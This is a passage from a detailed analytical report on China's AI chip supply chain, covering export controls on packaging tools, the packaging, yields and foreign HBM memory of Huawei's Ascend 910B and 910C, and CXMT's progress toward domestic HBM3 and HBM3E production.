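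BIS gave no specific reason for leaving bonders in their old category, but it explained its general reasoning when it introduced two new categories for less sensitive tools, 3B993 and 3B994. It wrote that these tools can help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones, so they do not justify a licence requirement for the whole of China. The same is true of most packaging tools. Flip-chip bonders, grinders and copper platers are used for phones, cars and ordinary computers, and no threshold like the ten-to-one ratio identifies the ones meant for AI chips.

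The argument for tighter controls on bonders follows from the HBM rule. BIS restricted HBM because Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks, and the restriction gave Chinese companies more reason to make their own, which requires bonders. Restricting TSV etchers slows the production of DRAM dies for HBM, but it does little to hinder a company that already has etchers or can buy them in China.

A narrower entry might address the objection about ordinary uses. The present 10 µm accuracy limit is too loose to distinguish HBM bonders from many others, since a 10 µm error is half the width of the 20 µm pads on JCET's interposers. BIS could set a much finer limit, or control bonders by their ability to stack thin dies with TSVs. But a finer accuracy limit would tend to cover hybrid bonders first, which HBM makers do not yet need, and it would not cover the reflow ovens used in MR-MUF.

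The effect of a new entry would depend on where suppliers are based. If BIS put bonders in the same category as TSV etchers, Korean and Singaporean companies would need American licences to sell them to any buyer in China, unless their governments adopted equivalent controls. Japanese and Dutch companies would remain exempt under the current rules, so their own governments would have to impose any restrictions.

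## How Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C were packaged, and with whose memory

Huawei followed the Ascend 910 with the 910B and then the 910C, which puts two of the 910B's processor dies in one package. Chinese companies probably assembled both chips, but most of the dies came from TSMC, and the memory in the 910C samples that TechInsights took apart came from Samsung and SK hynix. Chinese buyers built up a large stock of foreign memory before the American export controls of December 2024 took effect. As that stock ran down in 2026, Chinese accelerators became much more expensive.

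### The dies and memory in the 910B

CSET identifies the 910B's memory as HBM2E. Most versions have four 16 GB stacks, each supplying 400 gigabytes per second, for a total of 64 GB and 1.6 terabytes per second. One version, the 910B4, has only two stacks. The original Ascend 910 also had four stacks, but half the capacity and about a quarter less bandwidth.

The processor has 20 to 25 working AI cores, down from as many as 32. CSET suggested that Huawei may have kept a die of similar size and switched off faulty cores, or may have shrunk the die to fit more on each of SMIC's scarce 7-nanometre wafers. A 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, counts against the second explanation, because it gives the die's area as 666 mm², compared with 456 mm² for the original. Some of the extra area probably went to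 on-chip cache, which grew sixfold.

Examinations have mostly found that TSMC made these dies, although CSET had earlier believed that SMIC did. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs by April 2025, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Huawei got the dies through Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Patel, Nishball and Xie put the total at 2.9 million dies, while government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million. SMIC also made 910B dies, so later chips may differ from those samples.

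TechInsights found the same pattern when it took apart several 910Cs. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the dies came from TSMC. According to a longer copy of the story, the memory was HBM2E, from Samsung in one sample and SK hynix in another.

### How the 910C joins two processors

Huawei describes the 910C package in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It holds eight memory stacks and two identical compute dies joined by a fast link. *SMC-AI* (2026) gives totals of 128 GB and 3.2 terabytes per second, so each stack again supplies 16 GB and 400 gigabytes per second. Over a 1,024-bit interface, that is about 3.1 gigabits per second per pin, or half the HBM3 rate.

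Huawei may have struggled with the 910C's design at first. CSET found that early documents listed 50 cores for the best version, twice the 910B's maximum, and that later ones cut the number to 24. The chip Huawei eventually sold has 48.

Zuo and colleagues do not specify whether the two dies share an interposer. Lennart Heim, an AI chip researcher, concluded that they sit on two separate silicon interposers connected through an organic substrate, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025). BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip* reports his estimate that the link between the dies is 10 to 20 times slower than in Nvidia's packages.

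A later measurement supports Heim. *StrataCL* (2026) puts the link at up to 540 gigabytes per second. Nvidia advertises 10 terabytes per second between the two dies of its Blackwell chip, about 19 times as much. At HBM3's 6.4 gigabits per second per wire, 540 gigabytes per second would need only 675 wires. The finest silicon wiring described earlier could fit those wires into about half a millimetre of one layer. If the dies shared a silicon interposer, Huawei would have had little reason to make the link so slow.

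Two interposers are also easier to make than one shared interposer. One die and four stacks the size of those in the original Ascend cover about 1,050 mm², or 1.2 reticles, not counting the gaps between them. A shared interposer would have to cover at least 2.4 reticles, close to the 3-reticle limit of SJ Semiconductor's silicon platform. With separate interposers, the factory can test each half before joining them, so a defective half need not ruin a good one.

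Each die in the 910C reaches its own memory at 1.6 terabytes per second but the other die's at no more than a third of that speed, so software has to treat the 910C largely as two chips. Zuo and colleagues, for example, gave each die its own section of a large language model.

### Who assembles the chips

SJ Semiconductor is the most likely packager, although the evidence is indirect. United Daily News names it as Huawei's supplier. In August 2025, DigiTimes called it a key Huawei partner and reported that it had completed a third factory in Jiangyin (Wang, *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*). The timing also fits, since its multi-chip revenue rose sharply in 2023, soon after the 910B appeared.

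SJ Semiconductor's sales were also large enough for it to have packaged all of Huawei's Ascends. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If Huawei shipped half of them in the first six months, SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue for that period would come to about 4,400 yuan ($600) per chip. That is a plausible packaging fee, but it doesn't rule out a second packager.

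### Reported yields

Reports of Ascend yields often don't distinguish the yield of the processor die from that of the finished package. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relays figures from Reuters, and Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal to NVIDIA H100* quotes the Financial Times. The final row comes from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

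| Source | Date | Yield | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | November 2024 | 20% for the 910C | Dies, as Trivium China interprets it |
| Reuters | November 2024 | 50% for the 910B | Unclear, probably dies |
| Financial Times | February 2025 | Close to 40%, up from 20% a year before | "Functional chips" from the production line, probably dies |
| CSIS | March 2025 | About 20% | Fully working 910B dies from SMIC |
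| CSIS | March 2025 | About 75% | 910C packages that survive assembly |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 80% | Finished packages, an assumption used in a model |

The two Reuters figures are hard to reconcile if both describe dies, because the 910C uses the same die as the 910B. The 20% figure may come from multiplying yields together. If half of all dies work, two picked at random will both work a quarter of the time, and losing a fifth of those pairs in assembly leaves 20%. But a factory would test its dies before pairing them, so this calculation would not describe real production. The sources may also have used different definitions.

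CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times figure and put SMIC's die yield at 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield.

CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of these dies. At a 20% die yield, 16 work, enough for eight 910Cs, and six of those survive assembly at a 75% yield. A 40% die yield would give twelve finished 910Cs. Assembly failures matter because each one can waste two good dies and eight good memory stacks.

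### Performance beside Nvidia's chips

The table compares peak speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second (TFLOPS). The Nvidia speeds and bandwidths are from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), and the 910C's speed is from TrendForce.

| Chip | Year | TFLOPS | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 400 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
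| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |

The 910B has more computing power than the A100 but less memory bandwidth. The 910C nearly matches the H100's bandwidth with older, slower memory by using eight stacks of HBM2E where the H100 uses five of HBM3. It therefore needs 60% more HBM stacks, which were the hardest part to replace.

In practice the gap was wider than in the table. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, and that Ascend chips were unattractive for training. In Huawei's own, more favourable tests, Zuo and colleagues generated 1,943 tokens per second on each 910C, while DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on each H800, a version of the H100 made for China. Generating tokens depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so similar results are plausible, but Huawei's figure comes from a controlled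 benchmark and DeepSeek's is an average from a live service.

By the time the 910C reached volume production, Nvidia was already selling Blackwell. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that the 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's computing power. Huawei compensated by connecting 384 of the chips in one system, which has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's equivalent 72-chip system and uses 4.1 times as much electricity. Each Huawei system contains 3,072 stacks of HBM.

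### The stock of foreign memory

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. By their count, Samsung supplied 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. Buyers had more than a month's warning, because Bloomberg had reported the planned controls in August 2024. CSIS's sources gave no count but said that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production.

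The export controls cover HBM2E, although Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe them as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E. A stack supplying 400 gigabytes per second from the 96 mm² footprint in the original Ascend has a bandwidth density of 4.2 gigabytes per second per mm², about twice the limit.

Some HBM reportedly kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel, Nishball and Xie allege that Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics used the exemption for HBM already packaged with a processor. They say it sold HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company, and that the packaging company SPIL then mounted the memory beside a cheap 16-nanometre die. They think the solder was deliberately weak so that buyers in China could melt it and remove the stacks. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped.

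SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later calculated that Huawei had some left. The table reconstructs Epoch AI's estimate, which excludes smuggled memory.

| Step | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Stock in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 working 910Bs | 1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 working 910Cs | 4.9 |
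| Lost in failed packages, at 80% yield | 1.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stock in 2025, though it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It models Huawei using up the rest in 2026.

Whether Huawei had any stacks left depends on small differences in the estimates. SemiAnalysis counts more chips than Epoch AI, including 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. Those and the 2025 chips would hold about 7.9 million stacks. At CSIS's packaging yield of 75%, Huawei would have needed 10.5 million stacks to make them, slightly more than its whole share. Both dates are therefore consistent with the same stock.

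### Shortage and higher prices in 2026

By September 2026 Chinese chipmakers were relying increasingly on unofficial suppliers of HBM. These suppliers typically charge several times what buyers outside China pay, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard based on three people familiar with the matter. HBM was scarce worldwide, so the export controls were not the only cause.

Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% above what it had quoted two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller companies made similar increases. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a Bloomberg story from the same month, puts the 950DT increase at 60% and reports that Huawei blamed tight component supply.

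The price of a 910C board also rose, from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 by September. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a cautious price for HBM, which makes the 910C's 128 GB worth about $1,900, or 13,000 yuan. If HBM rose to about $38 per gigabyte, the extra cost would account for the whole increase. This is consistent with Huawei paying several times the normal price for HBM, but strong demand would also let it charge more for memory it had bought cheaply in 2024.

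### Whether memory or assembly limits output

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that HBM is the bottleneck. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would lack memory. They point out that Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

The next table estimates what Huawei would need to make a million working 910Cs in a year. It uses CSIS's yields of 20% for dies and 75% for packages, and a generous area of two reticles for each of the 910C's two interposers, so 31 interposers fit on a wafer.

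| Input | Needed | Possible supply |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 14,000 a month | 45,000 a month at SMIC by the end of 2025, for all advanced chips (SemiAnalysis) |
| Interposer wafers | 7,200 a month | 16,000 a month from SJ Semiconductor's main expansion when complete, for all multi-chip packages |
| HBM stacks | 10.7 million a year | About 2 million from CXMT in 2026 (SemiAnalysis forecast) |

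Only the memory requirement exceeds the supply, by a factor of five. The wafer figures don't prove that Huawei could use all of that capacity, since SMIC has other customers and SJ Semiconductor may not have finished expanding. But SJ Semiconductor's slow growth in early 2026, despite its new machines, also suggests that assembly was not the main constraint.

This seems to have become true only during 2025. In March of that year, CSIS thought Huawei probably had enough HBM for a million 910Cs, and it was more concerned with SMIC's yield and shortage of American tools. Processor dies could become scarce again as the TSMC stock runs out, which SemiAnalysis expected by mid-2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that limited production capacity was preventing Huawei from meeting demand, but did not specify which part of production was limited.

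SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic when it predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, the same number the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Half of these are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, non-HBM memory. The other half, about 750,000 chips, is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025. So the shortage seems to have limited the number of chips with HBM, while Huawei increased its total by using other memory in the rest. However, Epoch AI calculates its chip counts from the memory supply, so they can't independently confirm that memory was the limit.

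Better 2.5D assembly would increase output even when memory is scarce. If Huawei raised the packaging yield from 75% to 95%, the same number of memory stacks would be enough for 27% more working chips. Some of that gain might come from testing the two halves of the 910C separately before joining them, and some from better bonding.

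## CXMT's HBM from first samples to limited production, 2023 to 2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the country's best prospect for replacing imported HBM. The chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the Hefei city government started it in 2016, and the city's investment funds paid 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, trace its memory cell to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents in 2019. By 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier, but almost everything it sold was ordinary memory.

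### HBM2 and the work with Tongfu

CXMT started developing HBM in 2023, according to Cho's April 2026 South Korean news story *중국 CXMT 맹추격, 올해 HBM3·내년 HBM3E 양산 목표*, which relays DigiTimes. CXMT made early samples with Tongfu, but how they divided the steps is not public. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that Tongfu reportedly sampled HBM2, but that Tongfu's filings mention only DRAM and flash packaging. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that CXMT had been working closely with Tongfu for some time.

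In December 2024, TechPowerUp's *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips* (2024) relayed a Citigroup analysis and described HBM2 production as under way. Three days later, however, TrendForce reported that CXMT was sending HBM2 samples to customers and would begin low-volume production by mid-2025. TrendForce also relayed a Chinese report that Huawei's Ascend 910 series relied on CXMT's memory. TechInsights later found Samsung and SK hynix stacks in the 910Cs it took apart, so the claim was wrong for at least those chips.

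Cho instead reports that CXMT began mass-producing HBM2 with four DRAM dies per stack in 2024. Output was small either way. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue that year. Chinese chip designers also had little reason to want HBM2 while they had a stock of foreign HBM2E. A stack built to the original HBM2 standard supplies 256 gigabytes per second, while each stack in a 910C supplies 400.

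### HBM3 samples in 2025 and the missed production date

Forecasts for CXMT's HBM3 were right about samples but wrong about volume production. In June 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT's surprise HBM3 sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert* reported that CXMT planned to deliver samples by the end of the year. In October, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that Huawei and its partners had the samples. CXMT made the dies on G4, its 16-nanometre process. A South Korean article that tokenanalyst reposted on the defence forum puts each die's capacity at 16 gigabits, so a stack of eight would hold 16 GB, the same as each stack in the 910C.

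DIGITIMES also relayed claims that CXMT's yield was only slightly below Samsung's, but these may have been about ordinary memory rather than HBM. United Daily News made the same comparison that month, citing a Chinese trade outlet, and the only yield it gave was for DDR5, at a little over 80%.

ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서* (November 2025) reported that CXMT aimed to start volume production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026. Choe Jeong-dong of TechInsights told the site that CXMT would struggle to reach a yield of 40% by then, and he expected volume production around the end of 2026.

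Other forecasts were more optimistic. In February 2026 the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that CXMT would use about 60,000 wafers, a fifth of its capacity, for HBM3, and that Huawei would be the first customer. It gave these as annual figures, but they match other estimates of CXMT's monthly capacity. It concluded that CXMT had cut South Korea's lead from four years to three, because the Korean companies had begun mass-producing HBM3 in 2023.

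By April the plan was behind schedule. ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항* reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough materials and parts to make samples, and an industry source told the site that volume production in 2026 looked unlikely. The orders are better evidence than the company's targets, because a factory has to buy molding compound and other supplies before it can produce in volume. Several other reports, including Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*, rely on the same Korean reporting.

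In May, Digital Today repeated the 60,000-wafer plan and gave the end of 2026 as the target for mass production. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July. That month the South Korean business daily Edaily described CXMT's HBM3 as still at the sample stage. In August Edaily reported that CXMT had missed its first-half target because of low yields and an unstable process for making through-silicon vias (TSVs).

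### The move to HBM3E

Wang and colleagues suggested in June that CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. Customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027, when mainstream accelerators would be using HBM3E or something newer.

Earlier forecasts for HBM3E varied by more than a year. In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that volume production could begin in 2026. A month later, DIGITIMES expected CXMT to finish developing HBM3E only in 2027. In July 2026, analysts Baek and Ahn at the South Korean broker Hana Securities thought CXMT was probably still developing it for mass production in 2027.

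CXMT reached small-scale production sooner than the later forecasts implied. In late summer 2026, the American technology site The Information reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027, according to United Daily News (*長鑫HBM3E開始小量生產*). Tom's Hardware calls this risk production, a small early run before the process is fully qualified. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027 if the tests went well.

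On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of the sources expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT had started developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and had sent out two versions, a standard design and an updated one with changes meant to improve yield. Popa (2026) summarised the story in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, and The Standard printed it in full.

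The Information's report of production and Reuters' report of planned production probably describe different stages of production. CXMT would have needed a small run to make the samples, and "limited production" probably means the first stacks intended for sale. Tom's Hardware still listed limited production in November as due by the end of 2026.

One of Reuters' sources said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E. If the source meant bandwidth, each CXMT stack supplied less than about 1 terabyte per second, the midpoint between the two generations. That would still be around twice the bandwidth of each HBM2E stack in the 910C, so Chinese designers could gain a lot from memory that falls short of SK hynix's HBM3E.

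SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT began small-scale production, according to The Investor, a South Korean business site. The Information's sources put CXMT's lag in HBM technology at three to five years. The longer estimate seems closer to the truth, because the two-year figure compares SK hynix's mass production with a trial run. By June 2026, Samsung and SK hynix were both sending customers samples of HBM4E, two generations after HBM3E.

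### Reported yields

The figures below come from four sources, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Product | Source and date | Yield | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT HBM3, 8 DRAM dies | Chosun, September 2026 | 25–30% | Stacks that pass the initial check |
| CXMT HBM3, 8 DRAM dies | Chosun, September 2026 | 18–21% | Stacks that also pass final checks |
| CXMT HBM3, 8 DRAM dies | Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | About 25% | A model: 35% for the dies, 70% for stacking |
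| CXMT HBM3E | Reuters, October 2026 | 20–30% | Chips that meet specifications, layers not given |
| SK hynix, probably HBM3E | Reuters, October 2026 | About 70% | Chips that meet specifications, layers not given |
| SK hynix HBM3E | Asia Business Daily, May 2024 | Nearly 80% | Probably stacks of 8 |

The 25% to 30% yield figure for HBM3 comes from one Korean report with unnamed sources, although technology sites in several languages repeated it in September 2026. The Russian site iXBT, in *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), attributes it to the Korean news outlet Chosun. The Turkish site DonanımHaber gives the same figures and describes the same problems. Chosun's sources also said that only about 70% of the stacks that pass the initial check pass the final one, which lowers the overall yield to 18–21%.

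Wang and colleagues' estimate predates Chosun's and comes from a model rather than from people who saw production data. The two numbers are close, but they only weakly support each other because they cover different parts of the process. Chosun's 25% is the share of stacks that pass an initial check, while the model's 25% already accounts for DRAM dies that CXMT rejects before stacking.

Reuters' figures are the easiest to compare because the same two people gave a yield for both companies. Their 70% for SK hynix is lower than the nearly 80% that one of its vice-presidents reported in 2024, even though the company had gained two more years of experience since then. The number of layers might explain the difference. An older TrendForce story put typical HBM yields at about 65%, so 70% is plausible for the industry leader.

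### How yield falls with the number of layers

A simple model illustrates the yield gap between the two companies. If every layer has the same chance of being good and one bad layer ruins the stack, the stack's yield is the per-layer yield raised to the number of layers. For an eight-layer stack, a stack yield of 25% implies a per-layer yield of 0.25^(1/8), or about 84%, while a stack yield of 70% implies about 96%. The table extends the calculation to taller stacks.

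| Yield with 8 layers | Yield per layer | Yield with 12 layers | Yield with 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 9% | 4% |
| 25% | 84% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 86% | 16% | 9% |
| 70% | 96% | 59% | 49% |
| 80% | 97% | 72% | 64% |

The two figures for SK hynix could both be correct if Reuters' sources meant 12-high stacks. The company was concentrating on 8-high stacks in 2024, and in the last row the model converts an 80% yield at that height into 72% for 12-high stacks.

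Reuters does not give the stack height of CXMT's HBM3E either. If the 25% yield were for 12-layer stacks, the yield per layer would be 89%, clearly better than the 84% implied for HBM3. If it were for eight-layer stacks, the yield per layer would be the same as for HBM3, though HBM3E is more demanding to make.

By this calculation, CXMT would get half as much working memory from the same number of dies if it stacked them 12 high instead of eight. According to Tom's Hardware, SK hynix, the market leader, told investors that shorter stacks were a way to get more stacks from the same capacity.

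The model is too pessimistic about taller stacks in some ways. Faults in the base die, the molding or the final test can ruin a stack whatever its height, but the model compounds those losses with each added layer. It also ignores that dies are tested before stacking. In Wang and colleagues' model, 35% of dies pass that test, and 70% of the stacks built from them work. If only the stacking loss grew with height, the overall yield for stacks of 12 would be 35% × 59%, or about 20%, instead of 12.5%.

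Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Layers are harder to add in taller stacks because the dies are thinner and the gaps narrower. Wang and colleagues expect yields to drop below 25% when CXMT attempts 12-die stacks. The model also treats each layer as independent, although one warped die can spoil the joints above and below it. But makers can repair some faults with spare circuits or sell slower stacks at a lower grade, so yield depends partly on what customers will accept.

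### Vias, alignment and the choice of MR-MUF

Chosun's sources said the main problem was joining the DRAM dies rather than making them. They described forming TSVs as one of the most troublesome steps and said a CXMT chip can contain about 3,000 of them. DonanımHaber reported that CXMT also had trouble aligning and bonding the dies.

If a die has 3,000 vias and all of them must work, a yield of 96% per layer allows about one bad via in 67,000, while a yield of 84% allows about one in 17,000. So if vias caused all of CXMT's losses, it would need to cut its via failure rate to about a quarter to match a 70% yield with eight layers. In practice, other faults cause some of the losses, and manufacturers add spare vias that can replace faulty ones.

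SK hynix and its rivals had similar trouble at first. Asia Business Daily reported in 2024 that TSV yields for HBM3E had been around 40–60%. CXMT also faces American export controls on TSV etchers. The reported 3,000 vias are at BIS's limit for advanced DRAM, although the stack would probably exceed the density limit anyway.

Wang and colleagues are less clear about the cause. They call die stacking the major obstacle, but in their model the dies yield only 35%, compared with 70% for stacking. They also expect packaging to be more manageable because export controls hinder it less. Part of the disagreement with Chosun may be about how to count faulty vias. A bad via can count as a die fault if a test catches it on the DRAM wafer, or as a stacking fault if it shows up only after thinning and bonding.

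An industry source told ZDNet Korea in 2025 that CXMT had developed two methods of joining the dies and chosen mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which SK hynix uses, for HBM3. The other method was thermocompression with film, which Samsung and Micron use. Choe had heard that CXMT had been discussing MR-MUF internally since 2024.

CXMT has not said why it chose MR-MUF. ZDNet Korea suggested that it did so because the method suits stacks of up to 16 dies and the market leader had already proved it. MR-MUF also suits a company with low yields and restricted access to tools, because it needs fewer bonders for the same output and the ovens and presses it uses fall outside the American tool controls.

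It is uncertain whether CXMT has chosen MR-MUF. ZDNet Korea reported again in April 2026 that it had, but two months later Wang and colleagues still considered this debatable. The alignment problems don't show which method CXMT uses, because both require dies to line up precisely. If CXMT does use MR-MUF, it has to find its own ways to control warpage, as SK hynix did, and small sample runs give it little practice.

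### What the Shanghai packaging plant could make

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that the plant would open at the end of 2025, while an otherwise very similar story in United Daily News said the end of 2026. The later date was right, or at least closer, since Tom's Hardware listed the plant as under construction and due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports an investment of at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) and a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month, but doesn't define a unit.

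A unit could be a finished stack, a DRAM wafer, or a wafer of base dies with finished stacks on it. The size of SK hynix's HBM3 die helps narrow this down. It measures 10.8 by 9.8 mm, so about 600 fit on a wafer, enough for 75 stacks of eight before any losses. CXMT's dies may be larger.

| Meaning of "unit" | What 30,000 a month would involve | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Finished stack | 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 45,000 accelerators with eight each | Far too little output for the cost |
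| Wafer of finished stacks | 18 million stacks a month, from 240,000 DRAM wafers | About 70% of CXMT's whole DRAM capacity |
| DRAM wafer | 2.25 million stacks a month before losses | Matches Wang and colleagues' estimate of CXMT's HBM wafers |

The unit is almost certainly a DRAM wafer. If it were a finished stack, the plant would cost about $7,000 for each stack it could make in a year, but a 16 GB stack is worth only $240 at Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte. Wang and colleagues independently expected CXMT to use nearly 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026.

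At an overall yield of 25%, those wafers would supply about 560,000 working stacks a month, or 6.8 million a year, enough for about 630,000 working 910Cs at CSIS's 75% packaging yield. These figures assume that the plant is running at full capacity and that the 25% includes dies rejected before stacking. If the 25% excludes those dies, and 70% of dies pass testing before stacking, output falls to about 390,000 stacks a month.

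CXMT's output was far below those quantities in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had forecast that it would make 2 million stacks that year, which at a 25% yield would take around 107,000 wafers, or 9,000 a month. But HBM3 was still at the sample stage in July and limited HBM3E production was due only at the end of the year, so output must have been far lower than forecast. The new plant would not change that quickly, because a new stacking line takes time to qualify and CXMT would have to improve its yields at the same time.

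### What HBM costs CXMT in ordinary DRAM

Every wafer CXMT uses for HBM is one it cannot use for ordinary DRAM, which Wang and colleagues estimate delivers more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's own yields may make the difference larger. SK hynix fits about 1.85 times as many bits into each square millimetre of DDR4 as it does into HBM3. ZDNet Korea put the yield of ordinary DRAM on CXMT's G4 process at about 70%, which is 2.8 times an HBM yield of 25%. Multiplying the density and yield ratios gives about five, but this is a rough estimate because it combines two companies' figures.

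Wang and colleagues expect the share of wafers going to HBM to grow steadily:

| End of year | Total wafers a month | Wafers for HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

In one forecast, HBM reaches a fifth of CXMT's capacity two years later than in press reports from early 2026. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, 30,000 wafers of HBM a month would produce as many bits as 10,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM. CXMT would give up the output of about 20,000 wafers a month, or 6% of its total.

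Making HBM is expensive for CXMT when DRAM is scarce. The company's gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026, and it earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months. Wang and colleagues expect very low margins on its HBM, but they think the government will push CXMT to make more of it, and their forecast includes that pressure.

Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus for CXMT's share sale, and Tom's Hardware also reports that it lists no HBM project. CXMT intended to spend 20.5 billion yuan of the proceeds on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion on longer-term DRAM research. Its half-year report in August covered DDR5 and memory for phones but gave no HBM specifications, yields or output, according to United Daily News.

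The omission does not mean the HBM programme is small or unfunded. CXMT's profit in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times the reported cost of the Shanghai plant. The company also has reason to say little about a product that the United States is trying to keep out of China. But investors and outside analysts have no official figures, so nearly all the dates and yields come from models and unnamed sources.

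The shortage explains why CXMT would sell HBM3E despite a yield of 20% to 30%. If each attempted stack cost the same as at SK hynix, a working stack would cost 2.8 times as much at a 25% yield as at 70%. Reuters' sources expected CXMT's memory to cost more than comparable foreign products, and *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (Ko, 2026) linked its higher costs to low yields. But Chinese buyers were already paying unofficial suppliers several times the normal price for foreign HBM, so they could find CXMT's HBM worth buying.

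## Huawei's own memory and wafer-to-wafer bonding, 2024 to 2026

Huawei has pursued its own HBM instead of relying only on CXMT. From 2024 it reportedly led a group of smaller companies trying to make HBM, and in 2025 it announced two memories under its own names, HiBL and HiZQ. It has not said which factories make them. In November 2026 a conference programme listed a Huawei design that stacks memory by bonding whole wafers, a method that needs neither solder bumps nor thermocompression bonders.

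### The companies around Huawei

In April 2024 The Information reported that Huawei was leading a government-backed group to make HBM2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China to sidestep crippling US sanctions*. The group included the DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua and several packaging companies. It had two production lines and aimed for mass production by 2026.

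Three months later, the South China Morning Post described a Huawei HBM project with XMC, a foundry in Wuhan then controlled by YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. VietNamNet's account of that story adds that JCET and Tongfu were responsible for putting processors and HBM in one package. The two reports may describe separate projects or parts of the same one.

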